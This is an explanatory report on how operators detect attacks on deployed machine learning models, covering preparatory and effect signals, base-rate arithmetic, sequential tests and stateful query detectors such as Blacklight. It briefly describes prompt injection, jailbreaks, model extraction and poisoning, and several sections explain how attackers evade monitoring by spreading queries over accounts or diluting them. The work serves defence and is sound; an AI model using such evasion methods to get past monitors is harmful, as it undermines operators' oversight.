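# Detecting attacks on deployed machine learning models: signs of preparation and signs of effect

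## What counts as preparation, what counts as an effect, and where each can be seen

A deployed machine learning model is a trained model in everyday use. It scores loan applications, filters email, recognises faces or answers questions for people outside the team that built it, and some of those people are attackers. The model's operator, the organisation that runs it or builds it into a product, is responsible for catching them. Attackers usually have to prepare first, by opening accounts or trying out inputs, and this can leave traces. The attack itself can also leave traces in the input that carries it, in the model's answer, or in what happens weeks later.

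How much an attacker can try out depends on who may query the model. Many operators sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send an input and get an answer back. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, write that customers typically pay per query and see inputs and outputs but not the model's architecture or parameters. Anyone who can open an account can experiment. Outsiders cannot query other models this way. A company that scans its own network for malware has no reason to publish the scanner's verdicts. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, point out that an attacker may then have to guess the verdict from side effects, such as the malware no longer contacting the attacker.

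Operators face five main kinds of attack. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model misjudges it. In *model extraction*, the attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on the answers without permission. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and large campaigns of this kind targeted language models, including Claude, in 2026. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In *prompt injection*, the attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as a web page or a PDF, so that the model acts for the attacker instead. *Poisoning* corrupts the data a model learns from, which can include its users' messages. In March 2016, users of the forum 4chan fed abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations.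 Microsoft took it down within 24 hours of launch, according to *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE.

### One test, applied to a forged licence

A *preparatory signal* is evidence that existed before the attacker had the result they wanted. Linked accounts and trial queries are the common ones. An *effect signal* is evidence in the input that carries the attack, or in what the model does because of that input. Strictly, the successful input reaches the operator a moment before the model answers it, but the attacker has nothing left to do by then, so it makes sense to treat the input and its answer as one event.

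A lender that checks identities online might ask applicants for a photo of a driving licence and a selfie, which a model accepts or rejects as a pair. A forger who wants a loan in someone else's name can buy a fake licence easily enough. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico, announced in *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents* the seizure of two web domains and a blog belonging to VerifTools, whose operators sold counterfeit licences and passports that could get buyers past identity checks. Prosecutors allege that another supplier, OnlyFake, let customers choose whether the fake document looked like a flatbed scan or a photo taken on a table, according to eSecurity Planet's *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty*. Online identity checks commonly ask for these formats.

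The dates below are invented, but the order of events is realistic. *Lead time* is the number of days from an alarm to the harm it warns of, and it is negative when the alarm comes after the harm. Here the harm is the payout on day 20.

| Day | Event | Where the lender could see it | Signal | Lead time of an alarm that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forger buys licence images | Nowhere | None | None |
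| 1 | Forger opens six accounts from one phone | Account and network data | Preparatory | 19 days |
| 3 | Model rejects the first forgery | Query log, input, output | Preparatory | 17 days |
| 3–5 | Model rejects eleven altered versions | Query log, inputs, outputs | Preparatory | 15–17 days |
| 6 | Model accepts the next version | Input, activations, output | Effect | 14 days |
| 20 | Lender pays out the loan | Payment records | Effect | 0 |
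| 75 | The real licence holder disputes the debt | Later outcomes | Effect | −55 days |

How much warning an alarm gives depends on the attacker's goal and how often the logs are read, as well as on whether it detects preparation or an effect. An alarm on day 6 responds to an effect but still leaves two weeks to stop the money going out. If the forger had only wanted a verified account, for instance to resell it, the harm would have occurred on day 6 and the same alarm would have given no lead time. Evidence of preparation can also be found too late. A lender that reads its logs once a week, on day 7, finds the forger's twelve rejected uploads after another has already been accepted.

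Early evidence is also weaker. An alarm on day 3 will often be wrong, because honest customers retake photos when there is glare, families share phones, and few applicants are forgers.

Checking each upload separately can miss an attack. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California by getting through the automated checks of ID.me, an identity-verification company. He put photos of himself in wigs on fake licences that carried stolen personal details, then wore the same wig for the selfie. The two pictures matched because both showed him. According to MITRE, he collected at least $3.4 million before ID.me and the state's employment department identified the fraud. The face was consistent within each application, and an operator could see that it recurred under different names only by comparing accounts.

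### Where the line blurs

Taken singly, the rejected uploads of days 3 to 5 fit both definitions. Each rejection is the model's response to a forged input, so it is an effect of that probe. The forger can also learn from it what to change, so it is preparation for the next probe. The uploads can be classified once the result of interest is specified. If that result is an accepted forgery, all twelve rejections are preparation. This classification is easier to make in hindsight than on day 3, when the operator has one rejected licence and does not know whether a thirteenth upload will come.

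Extraction is harder to classify as preparation or effect, because the queries are themselves the theft. Each answer reveals a little more of the model's behaviour, and no single query completes the copy. The finished copy would be the clearest sign of effect, but the attacker trains it on their own machines, and the operator sees only the queries and answers. Lead time still has a meaning if the harm occurs when the copy becomes good enough to use, though the operator will rarely know when that is. Zhao and colleagues note that attackers can use earlier answers to choose more informative queries, which brings that moment forward.

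The same queries can also be both theft of a model and preparation for another attack. Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint, an email security company, was putting its spam model's scores in the headers of scanned emails. As Eykholt and colleagues recount, the researchers sent a large number of emails, collected the scores, trained a substitute model and used it to design messages that got past the real filter. A defender worried about model theft would count the bulk emails as the attack itself, while one trying to keep spam out would count them as a sign of preparation.

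Some preparation is never visible to the operator. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker does all the trial and error on another model and sends the target only the finished input. MITRE lists checking an attack before use as a separate technique and warns that it may be hard to detect, since the attacker can use very few queries or an offline copy of the model. Preparation can be similarly hard to see when the model ships inside a phone app. In a Chinese tax fraud that began in 2018, two people used a modified phone that bypassed the camera to feed deepfaked faces directly into a facial recognition app, and Eykholt and colleagues judge that the app allowed them unlimited attempts. Prompt injection can leave even less evidence, because the attacker writes a web page and waits for someone else's AI system to read it, without opening an account with that system's operator.

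### The data streams, from sign-up to complaint

A *data stream* is one kind of record that an operator can monitor. Account and payment data are the earliest stream, available from the moment of sign-up. They show only signs of preparation, such as one card paying for forty accounts or a batch of registrations in the same minute. They take up almost no space, with a few fields per customer, but they raise privacy concerns because they include names, phone numbers and card details. They also miss attackers who don't register. Attackers are known to use stolen logins and API keys, in which case the account data describe a genuine customer.

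Network data come with every connection and show the address, the device and the timing. They can link accounts that share no name or card. They are bulkier than account records, they reveal something about where people are, and attackers can easily falsify them. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, gives the example of a fraud detector in a May 2025 guide to its AI security requirements. The detector can no longer rely on a transaction's location as fraudsters move to VPNs and proxies, which hide where a connection comes from.

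The query log records who asked what, and when. It is the main source of preparatory signals, and in extraction it is also the closest thing to a record of the theft. Each entry is available immediately, but a pattern emerges only after several. Eykholt and colleagues found that an attack using only the model's answers needed 63 queries on average to find an image that fooled an ordinary image classifier, and 72 when the classifier had been trained to resist such images. Successive queries were nearly identical, so they stand out to an operator who compares them. But attackers can spread the queries over many accounts, and the operator then has to compare queries across all customers.

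Storage costs and privacy concerns limit detection. For a chatbot, ETSI advises operators to log timestamps, session numbers and response times, and to avoid keeping full prompts unless they are anonymised or troubleshooting clearly requires them. An operator can see a burst of activity in such a log, but not that forty prompts were rewordings of one request. Retention periods also limit detection. The guide's examples keep chat metadata for one year and the logs of a small open model for six months, so if an attack lasts longer than that, the records of its early steps will be deleted before it ends.

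The evidence shifts from preparation to effect at the input, the earliest stream that offers both an effect signal and a chance to block the attack outright. A forged licence may have the wrong font or traces of editing, and an adversarial image may contain unusual noise. The operator can check for these signs before the model answers, without using any history. Checking takes computing time on every query. Storing the inputs adds a security risk, because forgers could steal the licence photos and selfies and use them.

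Internal activations are the numbers a neural network computes on its way from input to answer. They can show signs of an attack's effect that the answer does not, and they are available while the model is still working, but only to whoever runs it. In ETSI's chatbot example, the operator does not monitor activations because another company hosts the model. Storing all of them is impractical for large models. A network with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces about one megabyte for every word fragment it processes, or about a gigabyte for a thousand fragments. A practical monitor would compute a score immediately and discard the activations. Anything it keeps is derived from the user's input and needs the same protection as that input.

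The output is the first direct evidence of what the attack achieved. A classifier's verdict takes a few bytes to store, while a language model's answer takes more and may repeat private details from the question. An operator can inspect an answer before releasing it, but this makes the user wait. If the system shows the text as the model generates it, the user may have read half of a harmful answer before the check finishes. Operators can also monitor totals. The guide recommends an alert when a fraud model suddenly flags an unusually high number of transactions, which could result from an attack or from a change in the customers.

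The last effect signals are downstream outcomes, such as a disputed debt, a chargeback or a user marking a message as spam. Engineers call them delayed labels because they later show the operator what the right answer would have been. They are the most reliable effect signals but also the slowest, arriving weeks or months later. In one of ETSI's planning scenarios, the authorities inform an operator that its chatbot has been serving misinformation campaigns for the past six months. To use these labels, an operator has to keep each decision, and enough information about the person to match it with the outcome, until the outcome arrives. The labels are also incomplete. A lender eventually learns which accepted applicants were forgers, but a rejected applicant never gets a loan to default on, so the lender doesn't find out about wrongful rejections unless somebody complains.

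### Attack stages and monitoring duties

Security teams already have a vocabulary for the course of an attack in MITRE ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE built it because traditional cybersecurity models do not fully capture the new routes that AI opens to attackers. The July 2026 release groups attacks under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's goals. Any signals from Reconnaissance, Resource Development (which includes creating accounts) and AI Attack Staging (tailoring the attack to its target) are mostly signs of preparation. Exfiltration (the theft of data or models) and Impact (the damage itself) mostly produce effects.

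The match is loose because ATLAS sorts techniques by the attacker's purpose, which a log does not record. MITRE notes that access to one API can serve to gather information, to stage an attack or to carry it out. For example, the forger's thirteenth upload looks like the previous twelve until the model accepts it. MITRE also counts poisoning the target model as staging, although the poisoning may already have changed the model's decisions. That change is an effect if the attacker wanted to make a spam filter worse, but preparation if the attacker wanted to get a particular message through it next month.

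Official standards require operators to collect much of this evidence but only recommend that they analyse it. The current European text, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), follows the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), and their monitoring provisions, under Principle 12, are nearly identical. Both use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Operators *shall* log system and user actions, and *should* analyse those logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour. Operators and developers *should* also monitor internal states where that would help against threats, and *should* track performance for sudden or gradual changes. Logging is the only mandatory provision of Principle 12, so an operator can comply without analysing its logs.

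Under a separate ETSI provision that bears more directly on preparation, developers who offer an API to outsiders *shall* apply controls against attacks through it, such as rate limits. A rate limit slows the trial phase, which gives an operator more time to notice it. Neither document sets a detection rate, a minimum lead time or a tolerable number of false alarms.

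## How false alarms limit both kinds of detector

Almost everyone who uses a deployed model is harmless, so even a detector that seldom flags harmless users can raise most of its alarms on them. This applies whether the detector looks for signs of preparation or signs of effect.

The *detection rate* is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise one, and it means little until the operator specifies whether a case is a query, an account or a week of traffic. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are hostile. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real attacks, which determines how many alarms a reviewer has to open to find one. Precision follows from the other three by Bayes' rule. With base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f:

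precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are hostile and flagged, and the denominator is the share that the detector flags, hostile or not.

Suppose a model receives 10 million queries a day, 100 of them hostile, and a detector catches 90% of the hostile ones with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per query. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is about 0.9%, and a reviewer would open about 112 alarms for each hostile query found. Catching all 100 hostile queries would raise precision only to about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% while still catching 90 would raise it to about 47%.

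Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to computer security. The fallacy is to judge what an alarm means without considering how rare attacks are. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers logged 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and falsely flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if it falsely flagged one in 1,000 harmless events, the office would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%.

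People stop responding to a device that is usually wrong, even if they could handle a hundred alarms a day. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and turned to studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm if half its warnings were false. Low precision can therefore lower the detection rate in practice, because staff ignore true alarms along with the false ones.

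Published test results can make a detector look much better than it would be in use, because testers often include a far higher share of attacks than an operator would meet. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. In test sets that mixed harmless and hostile cases, 16% to 86% of the cases were attacks or anomalies. One detector they tested themselves caught 77% of attacked sessions and falsely flagged 19% of the others. About half the sessions in their test pool were attacks, so about 80% of its alarms were right. If 2% of sessions were attacks, the same rates would make only 7.6% of its alarms right, with about 12 false alarms for every true one.

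Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. At the same 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues calculated a precision of 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% when all were "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. A false-alarm rate measured on one company's customers may not hold for another's. Operators therefore need *calibration*, which means setting the alarm threshold from their own past harmless traffic to keep false alarms at a chosen rate.

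### Counting flags by account

An operator can raise precision without improving the detector by acting only on accounts it has flagged several times. Suppose the same 10 million queries come from 500,000 accounts sending 20 each, and all 100 hostile queries come from five of those accounts. Suppose also that false flags are independent, so one flag on a harmless account doesn't make another more likely.

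| Flags needed per account | Harmless accounts flagged | Hostile accounts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 9,900 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 2 | About 94 | 5 | 5% |
| 3 | About 0.6 | 5 | 90% |

The chance that the detector falsely flags three particular queries is 0.001 cubed, or one in a billion. There are 1,140 ways to choose three queries out of 20, so a harmless account has roughly a one in 900,000 chance of reaching three flags. A hostile account gets 18 flags on average and is almost certain to reach three.

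This result depends largely on the assumption of independence, which doesn't hold for real customers. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about lethal doses on Monday will probably ask again on Tuesday. Suppose that all 10,000 false alarms come from 1,000 such accounts, whose owners trigger the detector with half of their queries. The false-alarm rate per query is still 0.1%, but nearly all 1,000 accounts now reach three flags. Precision falls to 0.5%, lower than when the operator judged each query alone. Requiring eight flags would still leave about 870 of these accounts under suspicion. Similarly, detectors that compare accounts with each other can mistake benign coordination for an attack, for instance when a whole class asks about the same homework.

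The attacker can also defeat the count by spreading the 100 hostile queries over 100 accounts, which requires 95 extra accounts. If each account sends only one hostile query, none can reach three flags. If the operator responds by acting on a single flag, it will again act against the 9,900 harmless accounts in the top row of the table. A better response may be to link the accounts through sign-up and network data and count flags for the whole group, though a careful attacker can avoid leaving such links.

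### Waiting for more evidence

A rule of three flags gives every flag the same weight and ignores the queries that raised none. In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a better way to add up evidence, the *sequential test*. The tester starts with a ratio of 1 and, after each observation, multiplies it by how many times more likely an attacker is to produce that observation than a harmless user. If the ratio rises to an upper threshold, the test raises an alarm. If it falls to a lower threshold, the test clears the user. Otherwise, the test continues with the next observation.

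*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) uses Wald's test to catch port scanners. In a port scan, an outsider tries to connect to many machines on a network to find services worth attacking. Scanners don't know which machines exist, so most of their attempts fail. The test assumes that a harmless visitor's connection succeeds 80% of the time and a scanner's 20%. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio of scanner to harmless visitor by four, and each success divides it by four. For a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 99% chance of detection, the upper threshold is 0.99/0.01, or 99. Three straight failures bring the ratio to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256 and triggers an alarm. Four straight successes clear the visitor.

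On a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the test detected 96% of scanners, after they had tried about four machines on average, and 4% of its alarms were false. Bro, an established tool that waited until a visitor had tried 20 machines, raised no false alarms but detected only 15% of scanners. Snort, another established tool, looked for five machines within 60 seconds. It detected 13%, and 38.5% of its alarms were false. Bro is now called Zeek, and its scan detector still works by counting, according to Zeek (2026). By default, it raises an alarm after a visitor fails to connect to 25 different combinations of machine and port.

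This result was easier to achieve than it looks, for two reasons. First, scanners made up 22% of the visitors in the comparison (813 of 3,624). The test wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless visitors, so if only one visitor in a thousand had been a scanner, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 8%. Second, the labels were partly circular, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. They classed 692 of the 813 as probable scanners because most of those visitors' connections had failed, which is the property the test measures.

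The errors also show that the test can go wrong when observations are not independent. Of the 33 harmless visitors that the test initially flagged, 29 were web crawlers and proxies. A crawler with an outdated list of links fails repeatedly for the same harmless reason, but the test counts each failure as independent evidence. An attacker can also evade the test by alternating between machines known to be running and machines being probed, which moves the ratio up and down by a factor of four so that it never reaches a threshold.

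The average delay before an alarm depends on how quickly an attack pushes the ratio up. Let a be the tolerated chance of a false alarm, and D the average amount by which the logarithm of the ratio grows per period while an attack is under way. D measures the information gained per period. The alarm comes when the ratio reaches about 1/a, so the approximate delay is:

delay = ln(1/a) / D

For the port scans, D is 0.83 per connection attempt and the formula gives 5.5 attempts, close to the 5.4 that Jung and colleagues calculated with a fuller version. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applies the formula to campaigns that copy a language model through many accounts, with weeks as the periods. If a is 1% and D is 0.5 per week, the delay is 4.6/0.5, or about nine weeks. A D of 0.5 means that a typical week of the campaign multiplies the ratio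 by about 1.65, which is weak evidence on its own. An attacker who halves D, for instance by mixing in ordinary queries, doubles the delay to about 18 weeks. The test would still catch the campaign eventually, but if the attacker has a usable copy after six weeks, the alarm comes too late and its lead time is negative.

The formula gives an average. It leaves out how far the last step overshoots the threshold, as in the port-scan test's jump from 64 to 256. It also assumes that weeks are independent, that the attack continues at a steady rate, and that the operator knows what both harmless and hostile weeks look like. The last assumption is optimistic, because in practice the operator has only past traffic to compare with, which limits how surprising any one week can appear. With the records available to Khilar, one week could add at most about 2.2 to the logarithm, and an alarm needed 4.6,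 so even blatant campaigns took about three weeks to confirm.

One quick approach is to treat each week separately and raise an alarm whenever a week looks more suspicious than 99% of past harmless weeks. This can work in the first week, but the false alarms add up. Over 16 independent harmless weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^16, or 15%, and over a year it is 41%. When Khilar ran this kind of rule on real chat traffic that contained no campaign, it raised an alarm within 16 weeks a quarter of the time. The actual false-alarm rate had drifted to nearly 2% per week, which is enough to explain why the result was higher than 15%.

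Sequential tests can avoid this build-up. In harmless traffic the running ratio has an expected value of 1 however long the test runs, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*, because the operator can check it every week for years and the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is still at most 1%. This guarantee makes the test slower to detect a real attack.

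### Does probing predict an attack?

An alarm about preparation can be wrong either because the flagged person is not probing or because they are probing but never go on to attack. Jung and colleagues measured only how well their test recognised scanning. Panjwani, Tan and colleagues (2005), in *An experimental evaluation to determine if port scans are precursors*, tried to determine whether scanning leads to attacks, using 48 days of traffic to two target computers at the University of Maryland.

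According to a University of Maryland press release (2005), more than half of the attacks followed no scan of any kind, and only about 5% followed a port scan. *Security Expert Finds Port Scans Not Tied To Hack Attacks* (Network Computing, 2005) gives the 5% as the share of attacks that followed a port scan but no other kind of scan.

If these figures are right, even a perfect scan detector would have given advance warning of fewer than half the attacks. The figures limit the detector's detection rate but don't determine its precision, which depends on the share of scans that are followed by an attack. Network Computing confused the two when it cited the 5% as evidence that few port scans result in an attack. The 5% is the share of attacks that follow a scan. Suppose that 40 out of 100 attacks follow a scan. If there were 50 scans in all, 80% of them were followed by an attack. If there were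 10,000, only 0.4% were, although the detection rate would be the same.

The researchers' methods may have made scans look less useful than they are. They classed connections of fewer than five packets as port scans, those of five to 12 as vulnerability scans, which check a machine for known weaknesses, and longer ones as attacks. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected in Computerwoche's *Port scans don't always precede network hacks* that the content of a connection matters far more than its length. The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 fitted its whole attack into one packet, so this scheme would have counted it as a port scan. The researchers also matched scans to attacks by network address, so an attacker who scanned from one computer and attacked from another would appear not to have scanned.

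Staff at the Berkeley laboratory blocked the addresses that Bro flagged as scanners. They told Jung and colleagues that an attacker usually broke into a machine within a few hours when the blocking failed, but took days or weeks when it worked. This was the staff's experience, with no controlled comparison. It is compatible with the Maryland figures, because blocking scanners can delay break-ins considerably even if many attackers never scan.

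How well either finding applies to machine learning models depends on the attack. Nearly every attack that builds an adversarial image by querying the target leaves evidence of preparation, because the attacker has to probe the target first. A transfer attack leaves no such evidence, like the Maryland attacks that had no scan before them.

### What an alarm justifies

The precision a detector needs depends on what the operator does with its alarms. Suppose that a missed hostile query costs the operator $1,000 and wrongly blocking a customer costs $50. Suppose also that a reviewer always recognises an attack, costs $60 an hour and checks 12 alarms an hour, which comes to $5 per alarm. The detector from the first example has a precision of 0.9%, so blocking everyone it flags prevents about $9 of damage per alarm but costs nearly $50 in lost custom. Having the reviewer check each alarm prevents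 the same $9 of damage for $5.

Blocking breaks even when the chance p that an alarm is real satisfies p × $1,000 = (1 − p) × $50, which gives 4.8%. Review breaks even at 0.5%. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm. The operator should lower that threshold until the next alarm it would add is only just worth its cost. The average precision of all alarms overstates the chance that this next alarm is real, because the cases nearest the threshold are the least likely to be real. Since review breaks even at a lower chance than blocking, the operator should set a lower threshold for review than for blocking.

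Capacity can be a tighter limit than cost. Reviewing 10,000 alarms a day at 12 an hour takes about 830 hours, the work of more than 100 people. Automatic blocking also ran into a capacity limit at the Berkeley laboratory, whose equipment could not handle thousands of new blocks a day. The sequential test flagged nearly 14,000 visitors in one day, mostly suspected worms, compared with the 122 scanners Bro had flagged. Jung and colleagues also warned that attackers could fake a source address to get an innocent visitor blocked. A model's operator faces a similar risk with stolen API keys, since banning a key cuts off the customer it was stolen from.

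Some responses to an alarm fall between a ban and doing nothing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes a detector useless, and it analyses "waiting-time policies" as an alternative. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers detecting impostors on calls, gives the example of phoning a customer back before a large transfer. More false alarms may be acceptable when the response is a callback than when it is blocking routine calls, since an honest customer loses only a few minutes. The same paper suggests checking only at valuable decisions, which can raise the base rate among the cases checked and therefore the precision.

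These cheaper responses suit preparatory alarms. Suppose that 20% of the accounts flagged for near-identical queries are probing the model, and that one in ten of those goes on to attack. Then only 2% of the alarms precede an attack. If the costs per account were the same as above, that would be too few to justify a ban but enough to justify a review or a temporary limit on the account's query rate. Such responses are possible because an operator with several days' warning can wait for more evidence, while one looking at a suspicious image that the model is about to accept has to block it or let it through.

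A review list can also make later effect signals more useful. If 2% of queries from listed accounts were hostile, compared with one in 100,000 across all traffic, the detector's precision would rise from 0.9% on all traffic to 95% on the listed accounts, provided it falsely flagged their harmless queries no more often than anyone else's. But a customer who tests a model with odd inputs for legitimate reasons could easily set off both detectors, so the operator would have to measure the false-alarm rate on the listed accounts separately.

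## Repeated near-identical queries to an image classifier: Blacklight and its successors

An attacker who can only send images to a classifier and read its answers has to experiment to make it misjudge a particular image. In a *query-based attack*, the attacker builds the altered image by sending the classifier many nearly identical trial versions. The operator receives almost all of them before the adversarial example is finished, which makes them the clearest sign of preparation that attackers of machine learning models leave.

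### Why the trial images look alike

Suppose an attacker wants a model to label a photo of a dog as a cat, while people still see a dog. Brightening one pixel slightly might raise the model's score for "cat" from 0.012 to 0.013, so the attacker would keep that pixel brighter. But a photo of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers, and testing them one at a time would take that many queries for a single step. Attackers usually make tiny random changes to all the numbers at once and note how the score moves. After enough trials, they can estimate the direction in which the score rises fastest, take a small step that way, and repeat the process. The trial changes have to be small because the estimate holds only close to the current image.

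The attack takes longer if the operator returns only a label, because the attacker then has to work out the score from how often slightly different copies receive that label. The standard form of one such attack, NES, sends 50 copies around each of four points, or 200 queries per step. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that NES needed 325,200 queries on average to fool a classifier of small images. The boundary attack needed 14,720. It starts with an image that already has the wrong label and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping that label.

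Attackers can avoid sending near-identical queries if they don't need the target's answers, as in a transfer attack, or don't care which picture the model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues note that their classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who would accept any mistake could expect one after about 13 ordinary photos.

### Comparing a query with its 50 nearest neighbours

A *stateful detector* stores earlier queries and compares each new one with them. Chen and colleagues built the first for this kind of attack. They trained a neural network to condense each image to 256 numbers that are similar for rotated, shifted or brightened versions of the same picture. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the operator closes the account.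 Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the classifier's training images would raise an alarm if sent in random order.

Using 50 neighbours was a compromise. Comparing with more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false-alarm rate, which forces the attacker to make the trial images less alike, but it also delays the earliest possible alarm. The benefit levelled off at about 50 neighbours, and with that number no alarm can come before the 51st query.

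Both attacks still succeeded against the detector, but the attacker needed a new account after every alarm. The boundary attack set off 288 alarms on average and NES 6,377, both about one per 51 queries, the highest rate the design allows. The stealthiest attack Chen and colleagues could devise that still had a good success rate set off 97. If each account requires a working credit card or phone number, altering even one picture becomes expensive. Storage costs the operator little. A customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute, the limit on Google's image service at the time, would produce 10.8 million in 100 hours. Storing 256 numbers for each would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost about 14 cents a month.

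Banning accounts does little to stop an attacker who has many of them. *Blacklight*, by Li, Shan and colleagues, describes an attack of 328 queries in which the attacker changed accounts after every ban. The detector caught six of the queries, and the classifier answered the other 322.

### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blacklight (2022) compares each query with stored queries from all accounts. It reduces every image to a short fingerprint to make the comparison fast.

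Blacklight rounds the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide. Neighbouring values of 101, 132 and 147 all become 2, and if an attacker changes them to 103, 130 and 149, they still become 2. Before rounding, Blacklight shifts the values by secret random amounts so that outsiders cannot tell where the bins begin. It then writes the rounded values in one long row and slides a window along it, 20 values wide for small images and 50 for large ones. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and gives 3,053 overlapping windows. Blacklight turns the contents of each window into a hash, a random-looking number that is always the same for the same contents. The 50 largest hashes form the image's fingerprint. Nearly identical images share most of their hashes, including most of the largest ones. If more than 25 of the 50 match those of any stored image, Blacklight raises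 an alarm.

Each fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes. For small images, searching a million fingerprints for matches took 4 to 8 milliseconds, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classifier itself. When Li, Shan and colleagues ran the 2019 detector on a million queries pooled from all accounts, it took 12 seconds to process each new query.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight with eight attacks on four image classifiers, running each combination 500 or 1,000 times. Blacklight detected every attack, on average after 2 to 8 queries for seven of them and after 18 to 42 for the boundary attack, which closes in on its target more slowly. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, the HopSkipJump attack needed 12,402 queries to succeed, and Blacklight raised its first alarm after seven. At 1,800 queries a minute, an attacker would send the remaining 12,395 in about seven minutes,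 so the early warning helps only if the response is automatic. Li, Shan and colleagues rejected each flagged query and left the account open. No attack then succeeded within 100,000 queries, and a false alarm left a customer with one image unclassified.

False alarms were rare on ordinary photos. The rate was below 0.1% per query in the main tests and 0.37% in a test that ran a million ImageNet photos without emptying the store. It also averaged 0.37% for Flickr photos that shared a keyword, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". These tests left out exact duplicates, which real customers send. An operator could exempt duplicates fairly safely, since an attacker learns nothing from sending a classifier the same image twice.

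*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) uses a different fingerprint. It blurs the image, keeps only the hue of each pixel, sums the hues in seven-by-seven blocks, and records how each block compares with its neighbours. It cannot work on greyscale images because they have no hue.

Later tests were less favourable to both systems. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis for Robust and Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack Defense*, mixed attack queries into harmless traffic at a rate of 1%. The first alarm still came after about five queries, but Blacklight flagged only 71% of the attack queries on average and PIHA 77%. About a fifth of the queries they flagged were harmless. One of the largest differences was for the SurFree attack on ImageNet, where Blacklight flagged 97.6% of attack queries in the original tests and 5% in the later ones. This may be partly because the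 attacker had to produce a particular wrong label in the original tests but any wrong label in the later ones.

### A ceiling on detection

A similarity test with a looser threshold catches more attacks but also matches more unrelated photos. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues worked out this trade-off for a simple model in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

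In the model, an image is a point with d coordinates, one per pixel value. The detector rounds each coordinate to the nearest whole number, which divides the space into cells one unit wide. It raises an alarm when two queries fall into the same cell. Each natural image has its own cell and usually lies near the centre, but with probability f, the false-alarm rate, it falls into another cell. The attacker starts from a natural image and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation b to every coordinate. The detector misses the resulting trial query if the noise moves it out of the cell.

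The best case for the detector is an image exactly in the centre of its cell, where the noise has to exceed 0.5 in some coordinate to carry it out. If F is the normal distribution function, a single coordinate stays inside with probability 2F(0.5/b) − 1. All d coordinates stay inside with that probability raised to the power d, and the query escapes if even one does not. The natural image was in its own cell to begin with at least 1 − f of the time, so:

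detection rate ≤ 1 − [1 − (2F(0.5/b) − 1)^d] × (1 − f)

The formula that Hooda and colleagues printed is looser. In place of the first square bracket it has (2 − 2F(0.5/b))^d, the chance that every coordinate leaves the cell, although one is enough. Their inequality is still true, but with 100 coordinates its ceiling is practically 100% for any spread in the table below, so it rules out nothing. The corrected version gives these ceilings for d = 100:

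| Spread of the attack queries (b) | Ceiling at 1% false alarms | Ceiling at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.15 | 92% | 93% |
| 0.20 | 29% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% |

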